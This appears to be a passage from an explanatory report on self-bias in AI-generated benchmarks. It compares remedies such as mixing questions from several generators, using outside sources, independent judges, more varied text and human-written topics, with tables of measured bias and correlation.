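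The table shows the effect in mathematics. The correlation measures how closely the models' scores on the generated test match their scores on a human-written one.

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Merged topics only | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| Reworded questions only | 0.107 | 0.795 |
| Reconsidered answers only | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.837 |
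| All three, mixed in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All three, mixed in adjusted shares | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Across all the subjects and writing methods tested, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 and the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the reduction in bias came from mixing the tests. Reconsidering the reference answers had a surprisingly small effect, given how much of the bias came from wrong reference answers, probably because it corrected few of them. The share that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

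Mixing questions from several models reduces self-bias largely by dilution. If three models contribute equally, each writes a third of the test, so a self-bias of 0.10 should shrink to about 0.03. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Mixing makes the test fairer among the contributing models, but it does not remove the wrong answers, and a model that contributed nothing could be at a disadvantage.

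### What each remedy fixes

The available remedies deal with different problems, so a tester may need more than one.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several generators | One model's favourite topics, style and mistakes | Gaps and mistakes the models share |
| Outside sources | Facts the generator doesn't know | Subjects missing from the sources |
| An independent judge | A model's preference for its own answers | Questions that suit their author |
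| More varied text | Part of the advantage of a familiar style | Biased grading and wrong reference answers |
| Human-written topics | Subjects the generator wouldn't choose | The generator's style and mistakes |

Using several generators helps most when they differ. In *The Token Games*, only Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote puzzles about lambda calculus, a formal system for describing computation, and GPT-5.5 wrote all 28 puzzles about elliptic-curve cryptography. But many of the models' gaps overlap. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on human-written riddles, ciphers and logic puzzles. The best, GPT-6.1, solved 74.8% of a shared set of 255. Adding the second-best model's solutions raised the total by only one puzzle, though all nine models together solved 91%. These figures measure solving rather than writing, but they suggest that the next-highest scorer may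 not be the most useful second generator.

A stronger generator can also expose weaknesses that earlier ones missed. In *MathDuels*, 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models were too hard for at least one of the three previous best solvers, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. The paper bases the first figure on 275 problems, but two models writing 30 each would have produced only 60, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

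Giving the generator outside sources, as AutoBencher did with Wikipedia articles, addresses the original objection most directly, because the generator can copy a fact it has never learned into a question and its reference answer. An independent judge helps less, since some self-bias remained when MetricX-QE did the scoring. When a program can check the answer, as with the Python puzzles, no model's preferences affect the grade.

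More varied text reduces self-bias less reliably when the model that wrote it also grades the answers. In that case, choosing the most varied texts instead of the most repetitive ones reduced Gemini's self-bias from −0.400 to −0.250 and Claude's from −0.685 to −0.600. GPT's went only from −0.280 to −0.265, a change small enough to be chance.

Human-written topics can't remove self-bias by themselves. Xu and colleagues gave all three models the same fixed lists of topics, styles and lengths, and each model still favoured itself. A topic list is still useful because it can include subjects no generator would have suggested. If the list includes an obscure Bolivian river, the generator can write a question about its length, but somebody still has to look up the answer.
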